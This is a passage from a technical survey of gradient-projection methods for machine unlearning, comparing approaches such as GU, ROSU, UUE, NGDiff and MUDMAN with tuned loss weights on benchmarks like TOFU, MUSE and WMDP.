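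A developer can detect this fault by taking the inner product of the final update with each protected gradient. The product will be zero for the gradient used last and often nonzero for the others. The average retain loss can hide the fault.

### How the optimiser undoes orthogonality

Most projection methods alter the gradient and then pass it to an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each entry. Suppose g_r = (1, 1), and projection produces the safe direction (1, −1). If the optimiser scales the two entries by 1 and 0.1, the step becomes (1, −0.1). Its inner product with g_r is then 0.9 rather than 0, so most of the harm from the first parameter is no longer cancelled.

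Adam also keeps a running average of past gradients. This average may not be orthogonal to the current retain gradient, even though each past gradient was orthogonal to the retain gradient at its own step. AdamW, a common variant that Huang and colleagues used in their experiments, also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and this change bypasses the projection.

The harm is first-order, so halving the learning rate only halves it. To detect it, a developer has to compare g_r with the actual change in the parameters, because checking the projected gradient won't reveal it. The most direct remedy is to project the step after scaling, averaging and weight decay. Plain gradient descent without momentum or weight decay also avoids the problem, as does an adapter with the projection built in.

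Another remedy is to allow for the scaling in advance. If the optimiser multiplies entry i by s_i, the gradient p that it receives should satisfy

Σ s_i p_i g_r,i = 0.

With scale factors of 1 and 0.1, the gradient (1, −10) meets this condition. The optimiser turns it into (1, −1), which is orthogonal to g_r.

### Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning

*Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a method for language models, GU, around this idea. GU can be added to any gradient-based unlearning objective. It defines the inner product of two vectors u and v as uᵀHv, where the matrix H represents the optimiser's scaling. The main theorem states that an update leaves every retained loss unchanged to first order if and only if it is orthogonal, under this inner product, to the span of the retained examples' gradients.

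The first-order change in a loss is the ordinary inner product of its gradient with the step. The theorem's inner product, which is defined by H, gives the same value only if the gradients are first multiplied by H⁻¹, as Zhou, Zhang and colleagues do in a remark. H then cancels, and a step is safe if it is orthogonal to the retain gradients in the ordinary sense. H still affects which safe step is best. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues prove that the projected gradient lowers the unlearning objective fastest among safe steps of a given length, measured with H.

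The printed algorithm does not quite achieve this with Adam, because it uses the squares of Adam's scale factors where the exact condition uses the factors themselves. In the example, it would accept the gradient (1, −100), which Adam turns into (1, −10). The inner product with g_r is then −9 instead of zero. If the gradient's signs were reversed, the inner product would be +9 and the retain loss would rise.

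GU also adds the retain gradient to the update. This guarantees that the retain loss falls if the step size is below

2β‖g_r‖² / (M(‖p‖² + β²‖g_r‖²)),

where p is the projected unlearning gradient, β the weight on g_r, and M a limit on curvature. With M = 100, β = 1 and ‖p‖ = 1, a retain gradient of length 1 allows steps up to 0.01, and one of length 0.1 only up to 0.0002. GU measures retention by the KL divergence from the original model, so g_r is exactly zero when unlearning starts and the guarantee covers no step at all.

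In practice, GU works on the last few blocks of the model. It stores a small set of retain gradients for each weight matrix and refreshes them periodically. It keeps components of the unlearning gradient that also help retention, up to a limit. The table gives results for Llama-3.2-3B on 5 per cent of TOFU. Extraction strength measures how easily prompts make the model reproduce memorised answers, so it should be low for the forget set and high for the retain set. UNDIAL trains a model on its own predictions, adjusted to make the words to be forgotten less likely.

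| Method | Forget extraction | Retain extraction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Gradient difference | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| with GU | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| NPO | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| with GU | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| SimNPO | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| with GU | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| UNDIAL | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| with GU | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.69 |

GU helped SimNPO and UNDIAL a great deal and made NPO worse. Across 72 combinations of model, forget-set size and objective, GU improved retain extraction in 66 and utility in 62. Forget extraction improved in 38, stayed the same in 13 and worsened in 21. Projection cannot increase the first-order forgetting of a given step, so any stronger forgetting must come from GU's other changes or from the different path that training took.

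On MUSE's Harry Potter books, GU raised SimNPO's score for retained answers from 0.51 to 0.60 and lowered its forget extraction from 0.14 to 0.08. But gradient difference scored 0 for retained answers with or without GU. On MUSE's news articles, GU increased NPO's forget extraction from 0.10 to 0.12.

The results on WMDP's cybersecurity questions were also mixed. With gradient difference, GU raised MMLU from 47.7 to 49.4, still well below the original 58.5, while accuracy on the hazardous questions fell slightly, from 24.2 to 23.8 per cent. With CEU, another unlearning loss, MMLU was 26.9 with or without GU. With WGA, a weighted form of gradient ascent, GU raised MMLU from 25.5 to 55.0, but hazardous accuracy also rose, from 24.6 to 38.2, so much of the MMLU recovery may reflect weaker forgetting.

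Most of GU's benefit seems to come from ordinary orthogonality rather than the optimiser's geometry. In a test with SimNPO on the 3B model, forget extraction was 0.39 without GU, 0.21 with ordinary orthogonality and 0.17 with Adam's scaling. Retain extraction was 0.75, 0.76 and 0.78 respectively. Matching the projection to the optimiser gave a modest further gain, at least in the form that Zhou, Zhang and colleagues used. With plain stochastic gradient descent, GU still cut forget extraction from 0.42 to 0.20. GU added at most 3 per cent to the running time.

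### Abilities missing from the retained data

In the example of joint projection, the remaining direction, (0, 0, 3), does not harm either sampled loss. But the whole step would act on an ability whose loss has the gradient (0, 0, 1). Even projecting against each example's gradient cannot protect an ability that none of the examples exercise.

In the ablations by Huang and colleagues, the damage from leaving out same-task labels was almost entirely limited to that task. When the model had to forget only object regions, overlap on retained images dropped to 28 per cent without those labels. Accuracy on depth and surface direction, which the sample still covered, stayed within about 1.5 points of the full method's.

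A projection can also protect its retain set and still damage harmless behaviour close to the forgotten material. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (Yan, Liu and Jiang, 2025) combines projection away from g_r with training that makes forgetting harder to reverse. On MUSE's books, projection raised the score for retained knowledge from 32.6 to 49.6. But when the full method was used to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-2-7B, the model's refusal rate on XSTest, a test for excessive refusals, rose from 87.8 to 100 per cent.

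Yan and colleagues attribute this partly to their method's NPO loss, which can suppress harmless content near the forget set when applied too strongly. NPO alone also reached 100 per cent. NPO with a retain term but no projection reached 95.6 per cent, so projection did not prevent the extra refusals.

Curvature-aware methods depend on the sample in the same way. McKinney and colleagues warn that estimating curvature from a small batch would protect only that batch, so K-FADE combines statistics from thousands of passages. The model unlearned with K-FADE still produced gibberish on some prompts about cell biology, virology and genetics. The retained data for the biosecurity steps came from Wikipedia, while the forget set contained virology papers.

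Standard benchmarks can miss such damage. A model unlearned with ELM lost only 1.7 points on MMLU but responded to simple C programs with irrelevant text. McKinney and colleagues found this by comparing the original and unlearned models on a broad set of instructions and reading the answers that had changed most. Averages would have been less informative, because RMU and K-FADE left most answers nearly intact and changed a few radically. Once developers find a damaged ability this way, they can add examples of it to the retained data and run the unlearning again.

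Even on examples in the sample, a model's behaviour can change while its loss stays the same. Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first is correct. If an update changes them to 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the ordinary training loss is unchanged, but the model's second choice is different. The KL divergence from the original model rises from 0 to 0.22, so a retain loss based on it would increase.

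In *Loss is Not Behavior*, Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026) analyse this gap between losses and outputs for a range of gradient-based methods. They derive two "leverage" matrices that describe how errors on the forget set carry over to the model's outputs on forget and retained data, and find that existing methods account for this geometry only partially. Before unlearning, a developer can compute diagnostics from these matrices to judge which kind of gradient-based method is likely to work on a particular forget set.

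## When projection weakens or blocks forgetting

Projection can also make the model forget too little, even when it preserves retained behaviour. When the forget and retain data are closely related, projection can remove most of the forgetting step, because that part lies in the protected directions.

### How much of the step survives

Let φ be the angle between the forget-loss gradient g_f and the retain gradient g_r. Removing the component of g_f along g_r leaves a vector of length ‖g_f‖ sin φ. At the same learning rate, the first-order gain in forgetting falls to sin²φ times its original value, which is the fraction 1 − cos²φ from the introduction. If the developer rescales the projected step to the length of the original step, the gain falls only to sin φ times its original value. Cai, Choi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* that no other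 step of that length produces faster forgetting while leaving the retain loss unchanged to first order.

In the introduction's example, where g_f = (3, 4) and g_r = (2, 0), projection cut the rise in the forget loss from 2.5 to 1.6. Lengthening the projected step from (0, 0.4) to (0, 0.5) increases the rise to 2.0, but also increases the damage from curvature by about 56 per cent.

| Cosine between g_f and g_r | Gain kept at the same learning rate | Gain kept at the same step length |
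|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 84% | 92% |
| 0.6 | 64% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 44% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 14% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first row matches the average conflict that Xiao and colleagues measured on WMDP's cybersecurity task, so projection there should reduce forgetting per step only slightly. At a cosine of 1, every small step that raises the forget loss also raises the retain loss, so projection removes the entire forget update. PCGrad also stalls at this point. Projection removes the entire update at a cosine of −1 too, unless the method projects only when the gradients conflict.

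### When a subspace blocks forgetting

With a protected subspace, the relevant angle is between g_f and the whole subspace. UUE, the method in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, makes the limit explicit for language models. It inserts a square matrix U, initially the identity, after the feed-forward block in several middle layers and changes only these matrices. Let the columns of H_R be the block's outputs on retained text, and those of H_F its outputs on forget text. UUE builds a projector N onto the span of the eigenvectors of H_RH_Rᵀ whose eigenvalues are below a threshold γ.

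Every permitted change E to the matrix U satisfies E = EN. Its effect on the forget text is therefore

EH_F = ENH_F.

If NH_F = 0, this is zero for every permitted E, so no choice of loss, learning rate or number of steps can change how the layer represents the forget text. UUE normally solves directly for the E that pushes these representations towards the opposite of ones that favour the original answers, but here its formula gives E = 0. The poisoned labels on which plain projection failed in Hoang and colleagues' work came close to this case.

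### How entangled the gradients are

Cai and colleagues measured the cosine between g_f and g_r for image classifiers and for a language model on TOFU. It was positive in every setting, so gradient ascent conflicted with retention. The cosine was low when a classifier had to forget a whole class, and high when it had to forget a random 10 per cent of its training images or when the language model had to forget TOFU's fictitious authors. It was probably high for the random images because they come from the same distribution as the retained ones, so the same parameter changes raise the loss on both.

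Other unlearning methods face the same difficulty. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) measured entanglement as how much the forget and retain examples overlap in the original model's internal representations, then built splits with low, medium and high scores. Every unlearning algorithm it tested did worse as entanglement rose, though some declined much more than others.

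The next table gives accuracies, in per cent, from Cai and colleagues on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The target is the retrained model's accuracy. Unlearning-aware minimisation (UAM) uses no projection.

| Method | Whole class: forgotten pictures | Whole class: test | Random pictures: forgotten | Random pictures: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.0 | 61.9 | 60.3 | 60.7 |
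| GU | 0.0 | 58.6 | 100.0 | 61.7 |
| OrthoGrad | 0.1 | 59.0 | 65.4 | 52.5 |
| PCGrad variant | 0.1 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 50.9 |
| UAM | 0.2 | 60.9 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| ROSU | 0.0 | 61.9 | 60.7 | 58.7 |

Cai and colleagues tested GU, the method of Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, without its optimiser scaling. It forgot whole classes completely but almost nothing about random pictures. OrthoGrad and the PCGrad variant forgot the random pictures, but their test accuracy ended 8 and 10 points below the retrained model's. Forgetting under projection was therefore still possible with strong coupling, but it lowered test accuracy. On TOFU, the PCGrad variant forgot too much. It scored 0.98 out of 1 for removing memorised answers, while a model that had never seen those answers scored 0.35.

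### Retain-Orthogonal Surrogate Unlearning

Cai and colleagues propose Retain-Orthogonal Surrogate Unlearning (ROSU) for strongly coupled data. It builds on UAM, which takes a trial step that raises the forget loss, computes the retain gradient at the resulting point, and uses that gradient to update the original parameters. UAM's trial step follows the forget gradient g_f, so under positive coupling it also raises the retain loss, and part of the retain gradient serves to undo that rise. One ROSU update goes as follows.

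1. Project g_f away from g_r and stretch the result to a fixed length ρ. Call this trial step δ.
2. Compute the retain gradient at θ + δ.
3. Correct this gradient for the way the trial point shifts when the parameters change. Call the result v.
4. Replace θ with θ + βδ − ηv, where β sets the strength of forgetting and η is the learning rate.

ρ and β fix the length of the forgetting step, so coupling does not shrink it. Doubling β doubles the first-order gain in forgetting but quadruples the upper bound on damage from curvature. If the projected gradient is shorter than 10⁻⁶, ROSU skips the forgetting step and only descends on the retain loss. The projected gradient stayed above this length in all the records that Cai and colleagues checked, although it was shorter for random pictures than for whole classes.

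In all six image settings, ROSU came closest to retraining when the differences in retained, forgotten and test accuracy were added together. For randomly chosen Tiny-ImageNet pictures, the sum was 3.7 points, compared with 16.4 for UAM. But fine-tuning on retained data with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero gave a sum of 4.3 without projection. ROSU's model also kept traces of the forgotten pictures. A membership attack classed 47 per cent of them as absent from the training data, compared with 65 per cent for the retrained model.

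Both parts of the update were necessary. On the same task, the forgetting step alone reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance, while the corrected retain step alone left accuracy at 90 per cent on the pictures it was meant to forget. None of these ablations tested the stretched forgetting step without its orthogonality, so they do not show how much the projection contributed.

Protecting more directions did not weaken forgetting in a further test on CIFAR-100. When the gradients of two, four or eight individual retained examples were protected at each step, accuracy on the randomly chosen pictures to be forgotten stayed between 77.5 and 77.9 per cent, against a target of 77.7. Eight directions are very few in a network with millions of parameters, so the result is weak evidence about large subspaces.

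### Conflict in individual directions

A single cosine between the whole model's forgetting and retain gradients can hide large differences between directions. In *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning*, Bai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examine each weight matrix separately. For each matrix, let G_u and G_r be the gradients of the forgetting and retain losses, both of which training lowers, and let G = G_u + G_r. A singular value decomposition splits G into components, each with a direction v_i and a strength σ_i. The alignment along v_i is the cosine between G_uv_i and G_rv_i.

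Those two vectors add up to a vector of length σ_i. If both are much longer than their sum, they must nearly cancel. For example, (3, 1) and (−3, 0) add up to (0, 1), and their alignment is −0.95. In general, if σ_i is at most a fraction κ of the sum of their lengths, and κ is below 0.71, the alignment is at most 2κ² − 1, which is negative. Bai and colleagues also prove that where the conflict is strong enough, a small step along that component improves one goal only by worsening the other.

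The SSU method therefore keeps a fixed share of each update's components, choosing the strongest, and drops the rest. It needs only the combined gradient, so it doesn't compute G_u and G_r separately. If one gradient dominates, as with (−10, 0) and (1, 0), a component can be strong despite the conflict, and SSU keeps it. The components it drops were already small, so each contributed little to forgetting and did little harm.

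SSU's gains were modest. When unlearning a random 10 per cent of CIFAR-10, its average distance from the retrained model was 1.10 points, compared with 1.21 for SalUn, the best competitor. SSU had the lower average on all five random seeds. On TOFU, adding SSU to existing objectives improved the score by 0.0125 on average.

### When the average forget loss hides remembered examples

Some methods reverse the projection to keep the model from undoing its forgetting while it relearns related material. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, found that an average loss protects poorly here too. In their main test, a CIFAR-100 classifier that sorted pictures into 20 broad categories had to forget aquarium fish but still recognise four other kinds of fish, although all five shared the label "fish".

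Their first stage raises the loss on aquarium fish while holding the loss on the other 19 categories at its original value. This also worsens the classifier's performance on the remaining fish. The second stage repairs this by descending on the loss for the remaining fish, after projecting its gradient away from the gradients of the other two losses. During this stage, the average loss on aquarium fish stayed level, as intended, but the classifier's accuracy on aquarium fish climbed steadily.

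Relearning other fish lowered the loss on the aquarium fish that resembled them, while the loss on the other aquarium fish rose enough to keep the average the same. Suppose four forgotten pictures each have a loss of 5. If the loss falls to 0.1 on two and rises to 9.9 on the other two, the average is still 5, but the model recognises half the pictures again.

Cheng and colleagues respond by comparing the whole distribution of losses with the one at the end of the first stage. They sort both lists and take the root of the mean squared difference between matching entries, which is the Wasserstein-2 distance, W₂. In the example it is 4.9, although the average has not moved. The projection then protects

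(1 − α)L_f + αW₂²,

with α = 0.5. Even this leaves some slack. With that α, every loss could fall by 1 and the protected quantity would stay the same. Their guarantee therefore depends on how high the first stage pushed the losses. With 20 categories and ideal projection, it limits accuracy on the forgotten pictures to 1 per cent if every loss started at 13 or more, but only to 25 per cent if the lowest was 5.

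In the fish test, adding the W₂ term lowered accuracy on the forgotten training pictures from 18.9 per cent to zero. This stricter constraint also lowered accuracy on new pictures of the other fish from 87.0 to 78.2 per cent. In a test on celebrity photographs, where the forgotten and related faces also shared a label, accuracy fell from 81 to 25 per cent on new pictures of the forgotten kind and from 90 to 75 per cent on the related faces, so the method could not fully separate the two groups.

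### Relaxing the constraint

Developers can recover some of the forgetting lost to projection if they accept some harm to retained behaviour. Zhou and colleagues do this for a single retain gradient, using a tolerance that lets the retain loss rise slightly at each step.

Eigenvalue thresholds, such as UUE's γ and KUDA's τ, do the same for subspaces. In UUE, the change in the retained representations, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is at most √γ times the size of E.

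Suppose H_RH_Rᵀ has eigenvalues 9, 0.25 and 0.0001 along three axes, and the block's output on a forget text is (2, 1, 0.1). The table gives the smallest update that shifts one entry of the matrix's output on that text by 1.

| Threshold γ | Open directions | Size of update | Change on retained text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Third | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1 | Second and third | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| None | All three | 0.45 | 1.2 |

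Forgetting is still possible at the tightest threshold, but it requires an update 22 times as large as the unconstrained one. UUE also penalises large updates, so in practice it would cause little forgetting of this text.

On 1 per cent of TOFU, the threshold γ made little difference. Lowering γ from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the overlap with the forgotten answers from 0.318 to 0.332 and left utility at 0.52. Raising γ to 0.1 reduced utility to 0.50 and barely improved forgetting. Removing the projection made utility much worse and moved the model further from a retrained one.

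UUE's results with Yi-34B, a larger language model, fit the pattern of good retention and weak forgetting. MMLU accuracy fell only from 72.6 to 71.0 per cent. Accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions fell from 75.3 to 45.2 per cent, still well above chance, while cybersecurity accuracy fell almost to chance, at 27.4 per cent. The comparison doesn't include a run without projection on this model, so the weak forgetting may be due to the forgetting objective rather than projection.

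Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026), in *UNMERGE*, replace the hard constraint with a penalty. Let M be the change that training made to a layer's weights. UNMERGE looks for the part T of this change that belongs to the forget data by minimising

‖(M − T)P_F‖² + λ‖TP_R‖² + μ‖T‖²,

where P_F and P_R project onto the main directions of the layer's inputs on forget and retained data. The first term favours removing everything the layer learned along the forget directions, the second penalises effects on retained inputs, and the third keeps T small. UNMERGE then subtracts a multiple of T from the weights.

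With one forget direction and one retained direction at a cosine of c, the best T contains a fraction

1 / (1 + μ + λc²)

of what the layer learned along the forget direction. Take μ = 0. If the directions are orthogonal, T contains all of it. If they coincide, T contains half with λ = 1 and a tenth with λ = 9, where a strict ban would allow nothing. But subtracting half also takes half of what the layer had learned for retained inputs along that direction. The penalty makes this damage a matter of degree and gives up the guarantee that retained outputs stay the same.

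When removing whole classes from image classifiers, UNMERGE scored up to about 24 per cent better than a method of similar speed on closeness to a retrained model. Nearly all of its advantage over subtracting the whole forget component came from the retain penalty. UNMERGE does not work for randomly chosen examples, because their layer inputs do not occupy a subspace of their own. Tang and colleagues compute a separability score before editing, so the developer can tell that the method cannot handle such a request.

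### Whether the forgetting lasts

A model that no longer answers questions about the forget set may still contain information that later training can restore. Positive coupling makes this recovery more likely, whether or not the developer used projection. In the two-parameter example, an ordinary descent step of 0.1 on the retain loss also lowers the forget loss by 0.6.

Unlearning methods in general have performed poorly in tests. In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran hundreds of small experiments, following each unlearning run with a fixed amount of fine-tuning. Almost all the methods raised the forget loss at first, but fine-tuning typically brought it back down immediately. Most of these methods did not use projection.

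MUDMAN, the method they developed in response, uses a mask closely related to gradient surgery. The mask sets each entry of the unlearning gradient to zero unless its sign matches that of a running average of retain gradients. For g_u = (−3, 4) and g_r = (2, 1), the masked update is (0, 4), whereas SAGO would replace the zero with the entry from g_r, giving (2, 4). The signs agree for about half the weights, so the mask discards about half the entries.

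MUDMAN rescales the unlearning gradient to a constant length before masking, because the gradient otherwise shrinks late in unlearning and the updates become weak. On the smallest model, this raised the forget loss from 4.8 to 8.5, measured after further fine-tuning. MUDMAN also computes the unlearning gradient on a copy of the model that keeps relearning the forget data, so that the gradient again reflects knowledge that was dormant rather than removed.

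Sondej and colleagues tested MUDMAN on unlearning programming or hazardous biology in language models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters. After further fine-tuning, it outperformed TAR, an earlier method designed for lasting unlearning, by 40 per cent. Masking accounted for most of the improvement. Every run had a limit on damage to retained abilities, such as a one-point fall on MMLU, and masking may have helped mainly by letting the method unlearn for longer before reaching that limit. A stricter mask, which avoided weights that mattered to retained text in either direction, worked less well.

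These results concern masking of individual weights, not orthogonal projection onto or away from a subspace. Mandal and Gottwald's retraining test of projection itself was discouraging, because their face generator easily relearned the forgotten class. UUE has a more basic weakness if a developer releases its added matrices as separate parts, because removing them restores the original model. Multiplying the matrices into the neighbouring weights would prevent this.

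Quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory, could also reverse forgetting. If a weight can only take values 0.1 apart, rounding erases a change from 0.50 to 0.53. Rounding also moves the weights in directions the projection had excluded, so it can harm retention too. OpenUnlearning, the test suite that Cai and colleagues used for TOFU, includes stress tests for quantisation and relearning, but their published scores for ROSU cover only memorisation, privacy and utility.

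## Comparing projection with tuned loss weights

Projecting away from one retain gradient gives the same update as adding the retain loss with a weight that changes at every step. A developer could instead try several fixed weights and keep the best, without computing the two gradients separately. Two studies from 2022 cast doubt on whether gradient surgery does better than tuned fixed weights in multi-task learning, the field it came from.

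### The challenge from multi-task learning

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained models to translate English into two languages at once. They chose a small model so that the languages would compete for its capacity. For the weighted sum, they varied the share of French examples in each batch from 10 to 90 per cent, which is equivalent to weighting the losses, and tried six learning rates for each share. The best of these 54 models formed a trade-off curve between the two languages.

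PCGrad, MGDA and three other methods used the same learning-rate grid, batch size and number of steps. When the second language was Chinese or German, their results all fell on the curve traced by the weighted sum. Xin and colleagues also calculated the weights that several of these methods implicitly gave each task, and found that the weights hardly changed in most runs.

Romanian had 610,000 training examples and French had 41 million. A weight split of about 30 to 70 gave the best test results in both languages. The special methods settled near equal weights and did significantly worse on new text.

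*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) tested an even simpler baseline, the sum of the losses with equal weights. Training also used ordinary protections against overfitting: a penalty on large parameters, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and early stopping. On three image benchmarks, no special method consistently beat the plain sum.

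They found the same on Meta-World's robot-arm tasks, where PCGrad had made its largest gains. They stabilised training by storing more past experience and normalising rewards differently. The plain sum then matched PCGrad on the 10-task benchmark. On the 50-task benchmark, PCGrad's average was slightly higher, but the difference was not significant.

Kurin and colleagues suggest that the special methods work partly by reducing overfitting. On CelebA, a set of face photographs labelled for 40 attributes, these methods delayed overfitting much as a penalty on large parameters does. PCGrad can stop before it reaches a minimum of the summed loss, and its random order of projections adds noise. Unlearning usually has only two gradients, so the order makes no difference and only stopping before a minimum could reduce overfitting.

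The two studies differ on whether the weights need tuning. On the Cityscapes street scenes, the loss for labelling objects is about ten times the loss for depth. Xin and colleagues found that most of the best models were trained with less than 20 per cent of the weight on the labelling loss.

Poorly tuned baselines may explain why earlier papers reported gains. Across those papers, the error on CelebA ranged from 8.7 to 10.0 per cent for both the weighted sum and PCGrad. After careful tuning, Xin and colleagues measured 9.23 per cent for the weighted sum and 9.35 per cent for PCGrad. They also simulated the common shortcut of trying only three learning rates, spaced a factor of ten apart. Shifting that grid changed the best result six to seven times as much as changing the random seed.

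### Trade-offs that a weighted sum cannot reach

If every loss is convex, each of the best trade-offs minimises some weighted sum of the losses, so a sweep over the weights can find them all. But neural network losses are not convex, and *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) notes that a weighted sum can find only the convex part of the trade-off curve.

Suppose three models have losses of (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0) on two tasks. Under any weights that add up to 1, the middle model has a weighted loss of 0.6 and one of the others has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less, so no choice of weights selects the middle model, although neither of the others beats it on both tasks.

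In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) proved that this gap can arise even in two-layer linear networks, if the hidden layer has fewer units than there are tasks. The unreachable trade-offs tend to be the balanced ones. They confirmed this by training networks with a single hidden unit to predict three torques from a robot-arm dataset. With 100,000 random weightings, the results clustered around solutions that favoured one or two tasks. MGDA and a variant of it found balanced solutions that none of those weightings had reached.

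This result gives little support to projection in unlearning. For networks with one hidden unit, Hu and colleagues show that weighted sums reach every trade-off if the signs of the tasks' ideal predictions can be flipped so that no two have a negative inner product. This is always possible with two tasks, because flipping one sign is enough. Weighted sums also reach every trade-off when the network is large enough to fit every task perfectly. Hu and colleagues did not test PCGrad, and they say they do not aim to refute Xin and colleagues' experiments.

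None of these theorems covers unlearning directly. They describe the minimum of a weighted sum, but gradient difference raises a loss that has no upper limit, so its objective may have no minimum. In practice, the developer stops after a fixed number of steps or at a chosen level of forgetting, and the result depends on the path the parameters followed during training.

The experimental results do not necessarily apply to unlearning either. *PiKE* (2025) reports that task gradients rarely conflict in multi-task training of large language models, whereas the gradients for forgetting and retaining almost always conflict. Gradient surgery therefore has more conflicts to correct in unlearning than it had in translation.

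### Equal gradient lengths without projection

Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025), in *AutoScale*, trained with 19 random sets of fixed weights and found that the best sets made the tasks' gradients similar in length. The angle between gradients did not separate good weights from bad, and changing the weights cannot change that angle at a given point. Their method estimates suitable weights early in training and then keeps them fixed.

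Bu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, had already applied a similar idea to unlearning. Their method, NGDiff (normalised gradient difference), gives both gradients a length of one at every step and descends along

g_r/‖g_r‖ − g_f/‖g_f‖.

With a retain weight of ‖g_f‖/‖g_r‖, gradient difference never raises the retain loss or lowers the forget loss to first order, whatever the angle between the forget gradient g_f and the retain gradient g_r. If the two gradients point in the same direction, the update is zero, as it is under projection.

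In the introduction's example, g_f = (3, 4) and g_r = (2, 0), so the NGDiff update is (1, 0) − (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, −0.8). This weights the retain gradient 2.5 times as heavily as the forget gradient. Xiao and colleagues' PCGrad variant gives (2, −4), so reweighting and projection produce the same direction here, though the two rules usually differ. A likely weakness of NGDiff is that when g_r is small and mostly noise, normalising scales the noise up to unit length.

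NGDiff also sets its own learning rate. Every ten steps, it measures the retain loss a short distance ahead of and behind the current parameters, fits a parabola through the results, and chooses the step that would minimise the retain loss.

Bu and colleagues removed information about 10 per cent of the fictitious authors in the TOFU dataset from five language models. Each cell in the table gives verbatim memorisation of the forgotten answers, then utility on retained questions. The original models scored about 1 on both. Each fixed-weight column is labelled with the share of the total weight placed on the retain loss.

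| Model | 90% on retain | 50% on retain | 10% on retain | NGDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.81 / 0.99 | 0.03 / 0.31 | 0 / 0 | 0.02 / 0.75 |
| Falcon-1B | 0.04 / 0.43 | 0.00 / 0.31 | 0 / 0 | 0.02 / 0.43 |
| GPT2-XL | 0.03 / 0.38 | 0.00 / 0.25 | 0 / 0 | 0.05 / 0.79 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.81 / 0.85 | 0.01 / 0.32 | 0 / 0 | 0.00 / 0.72 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.41 / 0.52 | 0.01 / 1.00 |

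NGDiff more than doubled utility on Llama-2-7B compared with equal weights, at a similar level of forgetting. But Bu and colleagues tested only three fixed weights. The model hardly forgot at 90 per cent and lost most of its utility at 50 per cent, so a weight in between might have done much better than either. On Falcon-1B, a fixed weight of 90 per cent equalled NGDiff's utility. The evidence for NGDiff is stronger on Phi-1.5, where they tested weights in smaller steps and NGDiff still had the best trade-off.

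The automatic learning rate accounts for part of the gain. With a manually tuned rate, NGDiff's utility on Phi-1.5 was 0.61, still about twice the utility with equal weights. The manual search covered only three learning rates. The model failed to forget at the lowest rate, and its score on retained data fell by about half at the highest.

These tables include no projection method, so they can't be used to compare NGDiff with one. But they show that a changing weight can greatly improve on a few fixed ones without any projection. If a projection method beats the same few fixed weights, it may do so because of the changing weight.

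### How well projection papers tuned their baselines

Xiao and colleagues, who reported large gains from PCGrad and SAGO on WMDP, describe their tuning procedure in an appendix. They matched the methods' forgetting scores as closely as they could, then compared retention. They set both the forgetting and retention weights to 1.0 by default and swept each from 0.1 to 1.0 "when necessary" to match forgetting. Only the ratio of the weights affects the direction of the update, so the sweep allows a retention weight from one tenth to ten times the forgetting weight.

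A sweep like this can show that no fixed ratio on the grid does as well as projection, if every baseline is run on the full grid. Xiao and colleagues do not report the grid spacing or the number of trials per method, and a baseline that already matched on forgetting could skip the sweep.

Matching the two methods by their scores on the biosecurity questions doesn't ensure that they forgot the same amount. Gradient difference and its PCGrad version both ended at chance, but a model that has just lost the hazardous knowledge scores the same as one that has lost everything. Gradient difference may have reached chance well before the end of its run, with the remaining steps only damaging the model. An earlier stop or a larger retain weight could have kept more of its MMLU score.

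The useful ratio may also lie outside the sweep. With equal weights, their PCGrad variant has an effective retain weight of

1 + |cos φ| ‖g_u‖/‖g_r‖

when the gradients conflict, where φ is the angle between g_u and g_r. Suppose the cosine is −0.4 and g_u is 50 times as long as g_r. The effective weight is then 21, twice the largest ratio in the sweep. It would also fall as soon as g_r grew, which no fixed weight can imitate.

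Some forms of projection use more than one weight. Projecting each module separately gives every module its own weight, and projecting away from k retained examples gives each example its own. SAGO chooses between the forget and retain gradients separately for each parameter. Sweeping a single ratio of loss weights cannot reproduce these updates, but it is still the right baseline for judging whether they are worth the added complexity.

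Xiao and colleagues conclude that reshaping the gradients, "rather than re-balancing losses", is the key to a better trade-off. To support this, they would need a full sweep of the loss weights and a baseline whose weights change during training, such as NGDiff.

### What projection costs

Computing a separate gradient for each task is slow when there are many tasks. Kurin and colleagues found PCGrad about 35 times slower than the plain sum on CelebA's 40 tasks, but only 30 per cent slower on Cityscapes. On Meta-World's 50 tasks, a run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad.

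Computing a separate gradient for each task can slow training even when there are only two tasks. In Xin and colleagues' translation experiments, training fell from 11.5 steps per second to 4.8 when MGDA computed a gradient for each language. A model four times as deep, trained on the weighted sum of the losses, ran at 5.5 steps per second and translated both languages better. Using the extra computation for a larger model was therefore the better choice in those experiments, but a developer who has to unlearn from an existing model can't do that.

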